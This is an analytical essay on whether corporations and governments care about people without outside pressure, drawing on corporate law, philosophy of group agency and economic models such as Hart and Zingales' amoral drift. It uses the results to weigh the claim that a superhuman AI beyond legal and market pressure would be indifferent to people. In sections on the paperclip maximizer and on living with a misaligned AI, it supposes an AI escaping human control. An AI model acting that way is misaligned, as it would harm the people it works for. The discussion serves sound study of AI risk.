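# Whether companies and governments care about people without outside pressure, and what that implies for superhuman AI

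## The claim and where it comes from

Companies and governments consist of people, yet they act in ways that no single member chooses. A company owns property, signs contracts and goes to court, and it carries on when its staff, directors and owners change. Philosophers call such an organisation a group agent, meaning that it has aims and beliefs distinct from those of any one member and acts on them. Large companies and governments are also collective intelligences, groups of people organised so that they can solve problems no member could solve alone. An aircraft maker, for example, routinely designs and builds airliners, which no one person could do.

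Several writers have treated companies and governments as a precedent for artificial intelligence, because people created them and now find them hard to control. The argument below combines the different versions these writers have given.

1. Companies and governments have no concern of their own for individual people.
2. They treat people well when markets, the law or politics make it pay, and for that reason.
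3. A superhuman AI, meaning an AI system that outperforms people at almost all tasks, including strategy and persuasion, would be beyond those pressures. It would therefore be indifferent to people.

Few of the writers below hold all three. Several accept the account of companies and dismiss the danger from AI.

Indifference here means giving moral reasons no weight in decisions, whereas hostility means wishing harm. An indifferent, or amoral, landlord evicts a tenant because someone else would pay more, and would let her stay if she outbid them. A hostile landlord also puts her on the street, but does it to hurt her, so a higher offer would not change the decision.

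The claim also depends on the difference between two kinds of concern. Intrinsic concern means valuing a person's welfare for its own sake. Instrumental concern means valuing it because it serves another aim, such as profit or staying in office. Instrumental concern comes from external pressure, which is any penalty or reward that outsiders attach to how an organisation treats people. These outsiders may be customers, workers, rivals, courts, regulators, voters or the press.

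### From the limited company to the "institutional psychopath"

In *Corporate Capitalism's Moral Lack* (2024), the Canadian law professor Joel Bakan traces the modern form of the worry to the nineteenth century. He writes that businesses had usually been partnerships, whose owners ran the firm themselves and had unlimited liability for its debts and misdeeds. By the 1860s, English law and the laws of most American states let any business incorporate without special permission. Incorporation created a separate legal person to carry the liability, so investors risked only what they had paid for their shares, and many took no part in running the firm. People at the time noticed that a source of moral restraint had gone. Kristen Guest, whom Bakan cites, reads Stevenson's *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* (1886) partly as a story about limited companies, because Jekyll creates a second self to escape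 responsibility for what that self does.

Bakan blames the law and custom that made owners' wealth the corporation's overriding purpose, rather than incorporation itself. Monarchs and legislatures once granted charters sparingly, in return for canals, roads or universities, and charities and municipalities still incorporate without seeking profit. His claim therefore concerns organisations that put their owners' wealth first, and it may not hold for every large group of people.

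The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, was the first of these writers to make a link to thinking machines. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book from the 1950s, he warned that a machine able to learn would not be obliged to decide as its makers would have. He extended the warning to "machines of flesh and blood", by which he meant bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations that use people as cogs. He mostly feared that both kinds of machine would be too literal-minded, giving bad answers to people who had asked the wrong question. The philosopher John Ladd came nearer to the present claim in *Morality and the Ideal of Rationality in Formal Organizations* (1970), arguing that parts of the ideal by which organisations run are incompatible with ordinary moral principles.

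Bakan's own contribution is the comparison of the corporation to a psychopath, which is the version of the claim most people know. He made it in a 2004 book, *The Corporation*, and a documentary of the same name. He told Page in *Joel Bakan*, an interview for The Bookseller, that he had learned as a psychology student that a psychopath is unable to be concerned about anyone else. When he learned as a law student that a company must always serve its own interest, the connection seemed clear. Third Bit's *The Corporation as Psychopath* (2026) recounts how he asked Robert Hare, the psychologist behind the clinical checklist for psychopathy, to assess a publicly traded corporation against it. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Joel Bakan on How Good Corporations Are Bad for Democracy*, the items Bakan ticked include callous unconcern for other people's feelings, reckless disregard for their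 safety, deceitfulness and an incapacity to admit guilt.

The checklist is weak evidence about companies in general. The Business Ethics Blog's *The Corporation is Not a Psychopath* (2011) calls the diagnosis "utterly unsupported" by what the film shows. This is fair, because anyone can fill in a checklist from a selection of scandals. Bakan's legal argument is more serious. He writes, in a passage of the book quoted in Publishers Weekly's *The Corporation* (2004), that a company "can neither recognize nor act upon moral reasons" for sparing other people harm. He adds that it must cause harm when the benefits of doing so outweigh the costs. That is amorality in the sense defined above, and it would follow from the company's legal duties whatever its directors' character.

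Bakan accepts that companies do good, but in *The New Corporation* (2021) he argues that they may do so only where it also helps them do well: "Doing good for its own sake is out of bounds." In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of more than two hundred American chief executives, declared that companies exist to serve workers, communities and the environment as well as shareholders. Bakan replied that their legal mandate had not changed. He pointed out that the Roundtable had earlier asked the Trump administration to cut rules on power-plant emissions, clean water and overtime pay. This lobbying shows that the firms found the rules costly. It is weaker evidence of indifference, since a firm may share the aim of a rule and still think the rule a bad one.

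### Companies as artificial agents

A standard AI textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, argued in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012) that a large corporation meets this definition. The corporation has goals and makes plans. It keeps its knowledge in databases and in the heads of its staff, and it draws inferences through business procedures. It is also distinct from even its most powerful member, which is why Apple could fire its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. Kuipers put governments, unions, churches and non-profits in the same "genus".

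Kuipers thought none of these has a conscience, because an entity that cannot feel pain, fear, shame or guilt cannot regret what it has done. But he did not conclude that such an entity must behave badly, and he called the psychopath label "not necessarily true". His reasons come from American case law. Bakan had told Page that an oil company director who refused on environmental grounds to drill would be acting illegally, but Kuipers read the cases as giving directors more freedom. A 1985 Delaware decision let a board facing a takeover weigh the effects on employees, customers and the community, although in 2010 a Delaware court faulted Craigslist's directors for protecting the firm's culture at the expense of a shareholder, eBay. Kuipers concluded that directors may consider people other than shareholders if they can justify it by the shareholders' long-term interest.

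This allows for good conduct but not for intrinsic concern. A board that protects its workers because the shareholders will gain in twenty years still has an instrumental reason. Kuipers similarly appealed to the long run to argue against the view, which he attributed to the economist Milton Friedman, that competition eliminates socially responsible firms. More radically, he suggested that a company might learn to use the moral sense of its human members, as it already uses their imagination, instead of overriding it with "Profit above all!"

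The comparison reached a wide public in December 2017, when at least three writers published it within a few weeks. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction author Ted Chiang began with Elon Musk's story of an AI that covers the Earth in strawberry fields because its task is to pick strawberries. Chiang wrote that both this machine and companies lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether a course of action is a good idea. The people who run companies have insight, he argued, but capitalism does not reward them for using it, so society relies on regulation to restrain companies. He added that AI alarmists were picturing their own business habits when they imagined dangerous AI. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) disputes this last claim.

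Charles Stross, another science fiction author, put the idea in a catchy phrase. In *Dude, you broke the future!*, the text of a talk in Leipzig, Stross (2018) called corporations "very old, very slow AIs". He likened them to the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that makes paperclips until it has used up everything else. Whatever a company makes, it must also bring in revenue, because otherwise it goes bankrupt or a larger company swallows it. His main example of pressure working is the car. Cars did not come with seat belts as standard in the 1950s and had no crumple zones in the 1970s, and he credited regulation with the change. He also said that regulation fails when industries capture the agencies that oversee them and when rules arrive late. The European Union, for example, required notices about web cookies in 2011, long after other means of tracking had spread.

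No one person can claim the idea. A Boing Boing post (2017) names Chiang, Stross and its own author as holders of the "slow AI" view. Stross had been writing along these lines for years. His blog post from December 2010, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Open Letter to Charlie Stross* (2010), described corporations as hive organisms that seek growth and profit and try to avoid pain, in the form of lawsuits, prosecution and a falling share price.

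In *Emergences* (2019), the inventor and computer scientist Daniel Hillis argued that companies and nation states both develop goals that match those of neither their founders nor the people they serve. He explained this by Ashby's law, a principle of cybernetics under which a controller needs at least as many possible states as the system it controls. No chief executive or president has nearly that many. Hillis also observed that employees could once set aside a company policy when it was unkind in a particular case, but that they lose this freedom as companies write their policies into software. If Hillis is right, some of the decency that people have met with in organisations came from the staff. The psychologist Alison Gopnik replied that people had on average become healthier and safer as these organisations spread.

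There is much less literature on governments than on companies. Kuipers and Hillis include governments, but Bakan and Chiang see government mainly as the remedy. If governments also lack concern for individuals, that remedy works only while somebody keeps pressuring the government.

### A warning, a change of subject and a template

Writers have put the comparison to three different uses, which do not fit together well.

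Jeremy Lent used the claim partly to warn about AI. He wrote in Common Dreams in December 2017 that corporations, like a runaway AI, have "no intrinsic interest in human welfare", and that the people who fear such an AI are right to speak up. The economist Brad DeLong discussed the same resemblance with less alarm. DeLong (2018), in *Must-Read*, recommended Stross's history of the company as a template for thinking about future machines.

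Writers more often use the comparison to change the subject from AI to companies. Kuipers judged the risk of a robot takeover very small. In 2017 Stross saw little sign of self-directed AI, and Chiang was far more worried about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. Hillis accepted that superintelligent machines might take over one day, but asked why people did not first work out how to control the superhuman organisations they already had.

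The comparison with companies and governments also serves as a template for governing AI. Hillis proposed starting with an easier problem, designing something like the laws of robotics for corporations. *Can humanity live with a misaligned ASI?* (Matuschak, 2023) summarises Kevin Lacker's argument that people already live alongside companies and governments that are smarter and more powerful than any individual. Lacker reasons that people could live with a badly aligned AI in the same way, by making AI systems compete with one another and setting rules such as "no violence". Matuschak doubts that the resulting balance of power would benefit people or even spare them.

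Worrying about companies instead of AI requires no view about AI's motives. The warning assumes that a superhuman AI would be as indifferent to people as a company is, but that courts, rivals and regulators couldn't hurt it. The template assumes that they still could. Hillis said of corporations that it is "a matter of power balance", and much of the disagreement over AI is about who would hold the power.

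### What a fair test needs

Bakan remarked to Page that a psychopath can be charming for his own gain. The difficulty this raises is general, and a little arithmetic makes it plain. Suppose a factory can fit a guard to a dangerous machine at a cost *c*. Without the guard, outsiders would impose a penalty *p* in fines, lawsuits and lost custom. Let *v* be the amount the company would give up purely for the workers' sake. It fits the guard when

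*v* + *p* > *c*.

If the guard costs $100,000 and the expected penalty is $150,000, the company fits the guard whether *v* is zero or large, so an observer who sees the guard learns nothing about *v*. Concern for the workers changes the decision only when the expected penalty is less than the cost. If the expected penalty is $40,000, the company fits the guard only if *v* exceeds $60,000. Failure to fit it would show that *v* is at most $60,000, but not that *v* is zero.

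A company's stated reasons are weak evidence of whether it cares about people. If directors must justify every good deed as a strategy for enriching shareholders, as Bakan says, then a director who cares about the workers will give the same justification as one who does not. This also makes Bakan's thesis hard to refute by example, since he can attribute any kindness to strategy. But the thesis does predict that companies should treat people less well when outside pressure drops.

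Testing that prediction requires comparing similar organisations under different amounts of outside pressure. Stross's car example doesn't allow this, because engineering, incomes and what buyers wanted changed along with the regulations between the 1950s and today. A better test would compare similar firms before and after a court ruling that removed liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, from only some of them. Researchers call this a natural experiment because a real event changes conditions for some firms and not others, much as a researcher would by random assignment. Even then, some pressure would remain if managers expected the old rule to return or the newspapers to find out.

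Pressure can also push towards bad treatment. Investors can sue a firm that spends money on safety or sell its shares, and rivals can undercut it. This makes *p* in the arithmetic above smaller, and can make it negative. So if a company neglects its workers after deregulation in a market where any extra cost would ruin it, its behaviour doesn't show how it would treat them without pressure. Better evidence comes from organisations that have money or power to spare and that nobody can reward or punish.

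A fair test must also compare organisations with individuals under the same conditions. Kuipers pointed out that people would condemn an individual who treated others as mere instruments, though many accept it in a company. But individuals need pressure too. Kuipers also described a "Mr. Scrooge" figure who breaks no law but cares for nobody, and whom society corrects through shame and guilt. A review of Bakan's film, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The lunatic you work for*, gives the film's message as "firms make good people do bad things". Testing that claim requires offering the same choice, with the same stakes and the same secrecy, to people acting alone and to people acting for an organisation. If both groups neglect strangers equally when no one is watching, the fault lies with people rather than with organisations. Companies would then be a poor precedent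 for AI, because they would only be passing on the morals of their human members, and an AI has no human members.

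## Philosophical arguments on whether an organisation can care about people

A company can itself care about people only if it is an agent in its own right. Otherwise, "the company doesn't care" is a loose way of talking about its directors or shareholders. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in their book *Group Agency* (2011), and in separate papers, that some organisations are agents.

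List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions for being an agent: having something that works as beliefs, having something that works as goals, and being able to act on one's surroundings to pursue those goals in light of those beliefs. Pettit, in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, illustrates this with an imaginary six-inch robot that wheels about a table and sets fallen bottles upright. The robot counts as an agent, so the conditions are easy to meet, and they require neither feelings nor morals. A shipping line also meets them, because it makes forecasts, sets targets and sends its ships where it expects the most freight.

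List argues that such agents are real because people cannot explain some behaviour without them. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents in pursuit of profit, and scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. List reasons that if people can explain a thing's behaviour only by assuming that it has some property, they have a provisional reason to believe that it does. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields on the same grounds. The argument applies to firms and states but not to the pedestrians on a street, because treating them as one agent explains nothing.

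Some critics reply that a company, like a market, is only a web of contracts, and nobody believes that a market literally thinks bank shares are overpriced. Pettit compares this to arguing that animals cannot be agents because they consist of cells, as trees do, and trees are not agents. Unlike a market, a company has a decision-making structure that responds to new evidence.

List's argument suggests that companies may not care about people, because the economic theories he relies on mostly describe firms as selfish. He says a profit-maximising firm may fit the economic model of a self-interested agent better than any human does. But economists assume profit maximisation partly because it is simple, and a model that predicts prices well may be poor at predicting how a firm treats an injured worker when little money is at stake.

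### How a board can decide what no director wants

If a company's decisions always matched the views of most of its directors, there would be little reason to ask whether the company itself cared about people. Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) retells Pettit's example of a mismatch, in which three employees vote on whether to give up some pay for a safety measure. Suppose instead that three directors must decide whether to fit a safety device. All agree that the company should fit it only if the danger is serious, the device works and the company can afford it.

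| | Is the danger serious? | Does the device work? | Is it affordable? | Fit the device? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vote | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 3–0 |

The directors unanimously reject the device if they vote on it directly, but the company installs it if they vote on each question separately and then draw the conclusion from the results. The workers' safety therefore depends on the voting procedure, even though no director changes her mind.

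Voting question by question makes this company kinder than any of its directors, but it can also make a company harsher. Suppose a carmaker's board agrees to recall a model if it endangers drivers, passengers or pedestrians. Each of the three directors believes in a different one of these dangers and doubts the other two, so each would recall the car. But if the board votes on each danger separately, it rejects all three by two votes to one and doesn't recall the car.

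To estimate roughly how often this could happen, suppose each director judges independently and has a two-thirds chance of answering yes to each question about the safety device. The two procedures would give different results in about one case in five. In about one case in fifty, the question-by-question vote would overrule all three directors, as in the table. Real directors read the same reports and talk to one another, so the true rates could be quite different.

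List and Pettit proved in 2002 that other voting rules have the same problem as majority voting. Their proof covers any rule that accepts every consistent set of views members might hold, counts all members equally, and settles each question only from the votes on that question, using the same method for every question. On connected questions like these, any such rule will sometimes produce a contradiction or leave a question open. Pettit's simplest remedy is for members to check each vote against their earlier ones and, when they clash, decide together which to overturn. He concludes that a group that does this has a mind of its own.

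This is good evidence that a company's position can differ from its members' positions, but it is not yet evidence that the company cares about anyone. In the table, all the concern for workers comes from the directors. The procedure only combines their votes, and it would work the same way if they were voting on how to hide the danger.

### Whether a company can weigh moral reasons

Bakan argued that a company cannot recognise moral reasons or act on them. The philosopher Peter French had defended the opposite view since 1979. He pointed to a company's internal decision structure, which consists of its chain of command and the rules that make a decision count as the company's. A manager who follows those rules acts for the company's reasons, which may not be her own. If those reasons can include profit, they can presumably include workers' safety.

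In the earlier factory example, the guard costs $100,000 and would save an expected $40,000 in penalties. Suppose the company's rules tell managers to count a further $70,000 for each serious injury they prevent, whatever the courts or newspapers might do. If the guard would prevent one such injury, the managers fit it, because the total benefit of $110,000 exceeds the cost. They do so even if they privately think the workers are careless. The company then has intrinsic concern for the workers, even if no manager feels any.

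List argues that an organisation is fit to be held responsible when it can judge what is right and wrong and respond to those judgments, has the information it needs to judge, and controls what it does. He thinks well-organised companies can meet these conditions, and mentions their ethics committees and compliance departments. Such bodies are weak evidence of intrinsic concern, since a company might set them up to avoid fines.

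Pettit bases his argument on the fact that companies speak for themselves. Their authorised spokespeople make promises and give reasons, and the other members accept that these words bind the company. Outsiders can therefore challenge the company with reasons, as they would a person. Pettit adds that a company cannot excuse itself by saying that it is unable to tell whether selling toxic food is wrong, because it would have to understand right and wrong to say so.

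This is a good reply to the claim that companies cannot recognise moral reasons, but it does not show that they give those reasons any weight when nobody is watching. Pettit says members stand by the company's word because outsiders would otherwise not rely on it or cooperate with it. He also describes holding someone responsible as a practice that carries a penalty, in the form "Do this, or else". Both are external pressure. An amoral company could talk about ethics fluently and keep its promises as long as breaking them would hurt it.

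The philosopher Kendy Hess goes further in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* (2018), arguing that a company can meet Immanuel Kant's standard for morality without being conscious. Kant held that people must act on principles that everyone could follow and treat others as ends in themselves, never merely as tools. Hess argues that a company can adopt such principles and act out of respect for them. Where a decision calls for empathy, it can draw on information and insights that empathy has produced. Its members could supply these, much as Kuipers suggested that a company might use its members' moral sense. If Hess is right, an organisation without feelings can still treat people as more than a means to profit, even if most companies never do.

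Manuel Velasquez, a business ethicist, has long rejected this approach. He argued in the 1980s that an agent is morally responsible for an act only if the intention and the bodily movements that carry it out belong to the same being. A company has no body and its employees make all the movements, so he concluded that the employees bear the moral responsibility. His objection does not apply to legal responsibility. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) consider it hardly worth asking whether non-human agents can be legally responsible, because there is already precedent.

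List would answer that employees can cause what a company does without the act being theirs. A clerk who unknowingly processes a fraudulent payment helps carry out the fraud but has not decided to defraud anyone. Even if Velasquez is right, the rule about the $70,000 still protects the workers, whether the credit belongs to the company or to the people who wrote the rule.

### Guilt and blame

Amy Sepinwall, a professor at the Wharton School, objects that companies have no feelings. In *The Unemotional Corporation*, Sepinwall (2014) calls them monsters, meaning that they cannot appreciate what it feels like to be wronged, not that they are bent on evil. She grants, at least for the sake of discussion, that a company may be a moral agent. But she argues that only a being that can experience guilt is a proper target of blame, and that only a being with feelings can experience guilt. She concludes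 that a company is never blameworthy in its own right.

Sepinwall does not want companies to escape punishment. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation*, she says people may punish a company simply to deter it, though they could not justly do that to an innocent person. They may also punish it to get at the senior managers, because the company is their project. She thinks people need empathy to form a view of how the world should be, so she would let companies advise lawmakers but limit their influence over elections.

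Her critics have replied in two ways. Gunnar Björnsson and Hess argue in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017) that a company can have states that play the same role as guilt without the feeling. A firm might, for example, admit a fault nobody else had discovered, compensate the victims and change its procedures. Stephanie Collins, in *Organizations as Wrongdoers* (2023), claims that organisations can literally feel guilt, when their members feel it as members. On Collins's view, a company's guilt is useful only to the extent that the members who feel it have the power to change what the company does. If night-shift workers are ashamed of a policy that the board never discusses, the policy will probably stay.

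Sepinwall's conclusion is about blame, and a company could protect people even if it were not a proper target of blame. Her argument still raises a practical problem, because people can punish themselves through guilt for wrongdoing that nobody else has seen, and a company that feels no guilt needs an internal substitute. One example is a safety officer who can halt production and whom the sales director cannot dismiss. Without such a substitute, outsiders may be the only people who can penalise the company for treating someone badly.

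### The ferry and the responsibility gap

On 6 March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, flooded and capsized. The official British summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, records 193 deaths. Barry Sheen, the judge who led the investigation, blamed the captain, the first officer and the assistant bosun. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Blames 'Sloppiness' in Ferry Wreck*, he also accused the owners of "staggering complacency" and said a "disease of sloppiness" ran through the company from top to bottom.

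*The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise*, an account by the ship insurer UK P&I Club, describes a failure spread across the company. The captain had not confirmed that the ship was ready to sail, but he was following a system that all its previous captains had used and the company's senior captain had approved. The company's standing orders did not cover opening or closing the doors. Its ferries had left port with doors open at least five times before. Managers heard about some of these sailings, but the captains of the other ferries did not.

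Pettit uses the case to illustrate a responsibility gap, where an agent does harm and no person can be held fully responsible for it. List takes a more exact definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. On this definition, a gap arises when an organisation that can act, but that nobody treats as responsible, does something that no one else is fully responsible for, though a human who did the same thing would have been. A hurricane leaves no such gap because it is not an agent.

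English law had trouble with this. A coroner's jury found that 187 of the dead had been unlawfully killed (Spooner 1995, written for the bereaved families' association), and prosecutors charged the company and several individuals. But according to CULS's *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, a court could convict a company of manslaughter only if someone senior enough to count as its "controlling mind" had the necessary knowledge and fault. The court acquitted the company. Steamship Mutual, another ship insurer, says the acquittal showed how hard it is to find such a person in a large company with a complex management.

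The legal problem resembles that of the three directors. Suppose one manager knows that ships sail with their doors open, another has the authority to change the orders, and a third decides that warning lights cost too much. They may be grossly negligent together even if no single manager is, and a court looking for one guilty mind will not find it. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, examined corporate manslaughter in *Legislating the Criminal Code* (1996). A statutory offence followed its reports (Marson and Ferris, *Corporate Manslaughter*, 2019). Parliament created the offence in 2007, and the test is now how the organisation ran its activities, including the part its senior managers played.

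List proposes holding the company itself responsible and penalising it through its assets or operating permits. He accepts that members are responsible for what they carried out, authorised or designed, but doubts that their shares always account for all of the responsibility. Someone who shares Sepinwall's view could reply that the directors deserved blame for running ferries without any order to close the doors, and escaped it because of a gap in the law rather than in morality.

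Either way, a gap weakens external pressure, because neither the company nor its managers expect to be punished for a death. The Herald is better evidence that an organisation can neglect people without any of its members wishing them harm than that the company deliberately traded lives for money. Closing the doors would have cost very little and the owners lost a ship in the sinking, so a competent company that cared only about profit would have closed them. Experiments are needed to tell whether people also feel less responsible when many share a decision.

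### Whether indifference is necessary

One workable design in which an organisation gives people intrinsic weight is enough to show that organisations need not be indifferent to people. The rule about the $70,000 is such a design. A constitution can do something similar for a government. The US Supreme Court can strike down a law that both houses of Congress and the President support, and the constitution it applies protects individuals as well as the structure of government.

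An organisation's concern for people can be its own, despite the objection that it belongs to whoever wrote the rules. People also get their values from others, including parents and teachers, and nobody concludes that the values are not theirs. A better test is whether the rule still operates after the people who wrote it have left and when no outsider rewards it. By that test, a safety rule amounts to very little concern if shareholders can delete it in the first year it becomes expensive, and to more if they cannot easily remove it.

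Bakan could reply that the law forbids ordinary publicly traded companies from adopting such a rule. Piovarchy, writing in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy, points out that some group agents seem unable to respond to certain kinds of considerations. A company whose managers are allowed to consider only shareholders' returns would be an example, but it would be unable to respond because of its rules rather than because it is a group.

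None of this gives much reason to expect organisations to care. Pettit's robot needs only a goal, a view of the table and a pair of arms to be an agent. Moral judgment requires further structures, which somebody has to build, pay for and protect from people who would save money by removing them. List wants regulators to permit powerful organisations in high-stakes settings only if they have structures that make them fit to be held responsible. This requirement would be largely unnecessary if organisations usually developed those structures unprompted. The argument about AI starts from the claim that companies and governments have no concern of their own for people. So that claim can be true only as a generalisation about the ones people have actually built, and philosophy cannot supply the evidence for it.

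## Models of when firms and governments ignore people's welfare

A company can have rules that treat people's welfare as important in itself, but somebody has to want those rules and be able to keep them in place. Economists and political scientists have modelled the decisions of shareholders, managers, rulers and rulers' supporters. They assume what each person wants and can do, then work out what that person will do. Their models can show the conditions under which an organisation will neglect people, but not that real organisations lack concern for people, because the motives are assumed.

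### Friedman's case for profit

Much of the debate about companies goes back to *A Friedman doctrine* (Friedman, 1970), an essay in the New York Times. Friedman argued that an executive works for the company's owners and should run it as they wish. He thought they would generally want as much money as possible within society's basic rules, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom." In his view, an executive who spends more on cutting pollution than the law or the company's interest requires is spending other people's money, through lower dividends, higher prices or lower wages. Friedman compared this to a tax imposed by someone nobody elected. He did not object to owners who ran their own firms spending their own money on good causes.

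He also doubted that such an executive would last. The shareholders might fire him, or the share price might fall until new owners bought in and fired him. Customers and workers could leave for less scrupulous firms.

Friedman's proviso about ethical custom matters because a company that followed custom at the expense of profit would not be amoral. But he did not say what custom includes, and the last sentence of his essay mentions only open competition "without deception or fraud". Under that narrower rule, a company may poison a river if the law allows it.

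Friedman's essay is about how managers should behave, so it is not evidence of how they do behave. He did suspect that companies often described self-interest as social responsibility. For example, a large employer in a small town might pay for local amenities because they make it easier to recruit staff. Bakan says much the same about corporate good deeds, although he deplores what Friedman recommends.

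### How caring shareholders end up with an uncaring company

The economists Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, agree with Friedman that managers should serve the shareholders, but not that shareholders want only money. Many people pay extra for an electric car or a free-range chicken. Hart and Zingales ask why someone who would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 of pollution damage wouldn't want a company she partly owns to do the same.

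Friedman would say that the company should make the money and let the shareholder spend it as she likes. This works for charity, because a dollar does as much good whether it comes from her or from the company, but it fails when the company can prevent a harm much more cheaply than anyone else can repair it. For example, a Walmart shareholder who worries about mass shootings can't use her dividends to take back the high-capacity magazines the stores have sold.

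Hart and Zingales give an example with two business plans. The clean plan earns 100 and does no damage. The dirty plan earns 150 but does 60 of damage to people outside the company. The clean plan is better for society as a whole, because the dirty one produces only 90 once the damage is subtracted. Let λ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a shareholder gives to the damage. If she votes as though her vote will decide the matter, she chooses the clean plan when

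100 > 150 − 60λ,

which means that λ must exceed 5/6. A dollar of harm to strangers has to matter more to her than losing 83 cents of her own.

Suppose every shareholder passes this demanding test. The company will choose the clean plan, so its shares are worth 100 in total. Then a bidder who cares only about money offers to buy any shares at a price that values the company at 120. He announces that if he gets a majority, he will force the remaining shareholders to sell at a price that values the company at 110.

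| | If the bid fails | If the bid succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| She sells | Gets 120 and can buy back at 100 | Gets 120 |
| She refuses | Keeps shares worth 100 | Gets 110 |

The table gives values for the whole company, and each shareholder receives her fraction. She does better by selling, whatever the others do. Her few shares almost certainly won't decide the outcome, so she feels hardly any responsibility for the pollution that follows. Everyone reasons this way and sells. The bidder switches to the dirty plan and makes 30, although the same shareholders would have unanimously voted against that plan.

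Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift. It can hurt workers as well as neighbours. They mention bidders who profit by breaking informal promises that earlier managers made to employees, even when most of the old shareholders would have wanted the promises kept.

A wealthy person with a conscience would lose 50 by buying the company and cleaning it up, because the owners won't sell a company that earns 150 for less than that, and it is worth only 100 once it is clean. Everyone who cares about the pollution would rather somebody else paid. Hart and Zingales also assume that people feel responsible for harm they cause but not for harm they fail to stop, and that they get no lasting satisfaction from preventing it. They compare this to someone who picks up her own litter but walks past other people's.

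They support this assumption with two experiments. In one, half of the participants preferred to avoid having to decide whether to share some money. In the other, between 10% and 25% of households did not answer the door after a warning that a fundraiser might visit. These results show that some people avoid moral choices, but not that an investor would feel nothing about pollution she could stop.

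Hart and Zingales therefore consider two other kinds of shareholder. A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, feels guilty about damage she allows to continue, but they assume her guilt is proportional to her shareholding. With the numbers above, even a consequentialist who counted strangers' losses in full would launch a rescue only if she already owned more than five-sixths of the company. A follower of Kant, who acts only on principles everyone could follow, would refuse the bid of 120 if her λ were above one-third, and a company owned by such people would resist the drift. Hart and Zingales doubt that many investors think like this, because people who did would also not sell overpriced cars or shirk at work.

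The model supports part of the claim about companies, because the company in the example ends up ignoring outsiders even though every shareholder cares about them. This drift would occur even without the legal duty to put shareholders first, which Bakan blames. It requires a stock market and many small owners, so the argument doesn't cover a family firm or a government. Because Hart and Zingales treat the company as only a plan its owners pick, their model cannot settle whether List and Hess are right that a company could have moral rules of its own.

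### What has weakened the drift

The takeover in the example would be hard to carry out in the United States today. Courts in Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, have made it difficult to pay the last sellers much less than the first. If everyone gets 120, a shareholder who expects the bid to succeed has little reason to sell to a polluter. Many boards can also use a poison pill, which makes a takeover ruinously expensive unless the board agrees to it. In practice the bidder must then win a shareholder vote, and shareholders can reject the dirty plan. Activist investors, who buy a small stake and campaign for changes, also need other shareholders' votes.

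Hart and Zingales think the drift also continues because many directors and fund managers believe they have a duty to maximise the share price. These beliefs matter more than they used to because institutions such as pension funds and mutual funds held about 60% of American public shares by 2017, up from 16% when Friedman wrote. *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) quotes Larry Fink, the head of the asset manager BlackRock, who said in 2016 that investors had one responsibility, to maximise return, and that under this guidance a fund that told a company to fire five thousand people had done well if returns rose. Hart and Zingales call profit maximisation "amoral, not immoral".

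The later article gives more reason to expect decent behaviour from shareholders who get a vote. In its example, three equal shareholders of the retailer Costco vote on whether to stop using antibiotics to raise chickens. Stopping would cost the company 120 and benefit public health by 180. Each shareholder votes to stop if she gives other people's welfare more than two-fifths the weight of her own. With a hundred equal shareholders, about 2% is enough, because each bears a cost of only 1.2 but still considers the whole effect on everyone else.

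In the 2017 model, by contrast, a shareholder felt responsible only for a share of the damage equal to her share of the company. If a hundred equal shareholders used the 2022 formula to choose between the clean and dirty plans above, the required weight would fall from five-sixths to about one-twentieth. So the result depends heavily on how much responsibility a small investor feels, and Hart and Zingales assume that amount in each article.

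Actual shareholder votes offer a little evidence. In 2021, 81% of DuPont's shareholders asked the company to report how much plastic it released into the environment. At the restaurant chain Wendy's, 95% asked for evidence that its suppliers' workers were being protected, particularly from COVID-19. Managers opposed most such proposals. But disclosure costs companies little, and the votes were not binding, so they are weak evidence of how much money shareholders would give up.

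A founder who wants her company to keep behaving ethically can keep shares with extra votes, as the founders of Google and Facebook did, or leave a large block of shares to a foundation, as happened at the brewer Carlsberg. Hart and Zingales are less confident that writing a social mission into the company's charter would work, because courts rarely overrule a board's business judgment. An ethical rule is therefore more likely to last if its supporters control the votes.

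### Whether competition makes companies worse

Hart and Zingales (2017) show that competition can make shareholders more likely to vote for a less harmful production method. Suppose a company can make 10 units of a product, at a cost of 5 each with a dirty method or 10 each with a clean one. At a price of 20, it earns 150 with the dirty method and 100 with the clean one, as before. If the dirty method again causes 60 of damage, a shareholder votes for the clean one when λ exceeds 5/6.

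If rivals push the price down to 8, the clean method would lose money, so a clean company would have to close and earn nothing. The dirty method would still earn 30. Because competition has reduced the profit at stake, shareholders need to give up only 30 to prevent 60 of damage, and anyone whose λ exceeds one-half votes clean.

At that price, however, voting for the clean method means voting to shut the company. Hart and Zingales accept that its managers and workers might want it to survive, and might persuade shareholders to choose the dirty method. They also discuss a company with one rival that uses the dirty method. If the company chose the clean method, it could lose the whole market to the rival, which might then do more damage than the company would have done.

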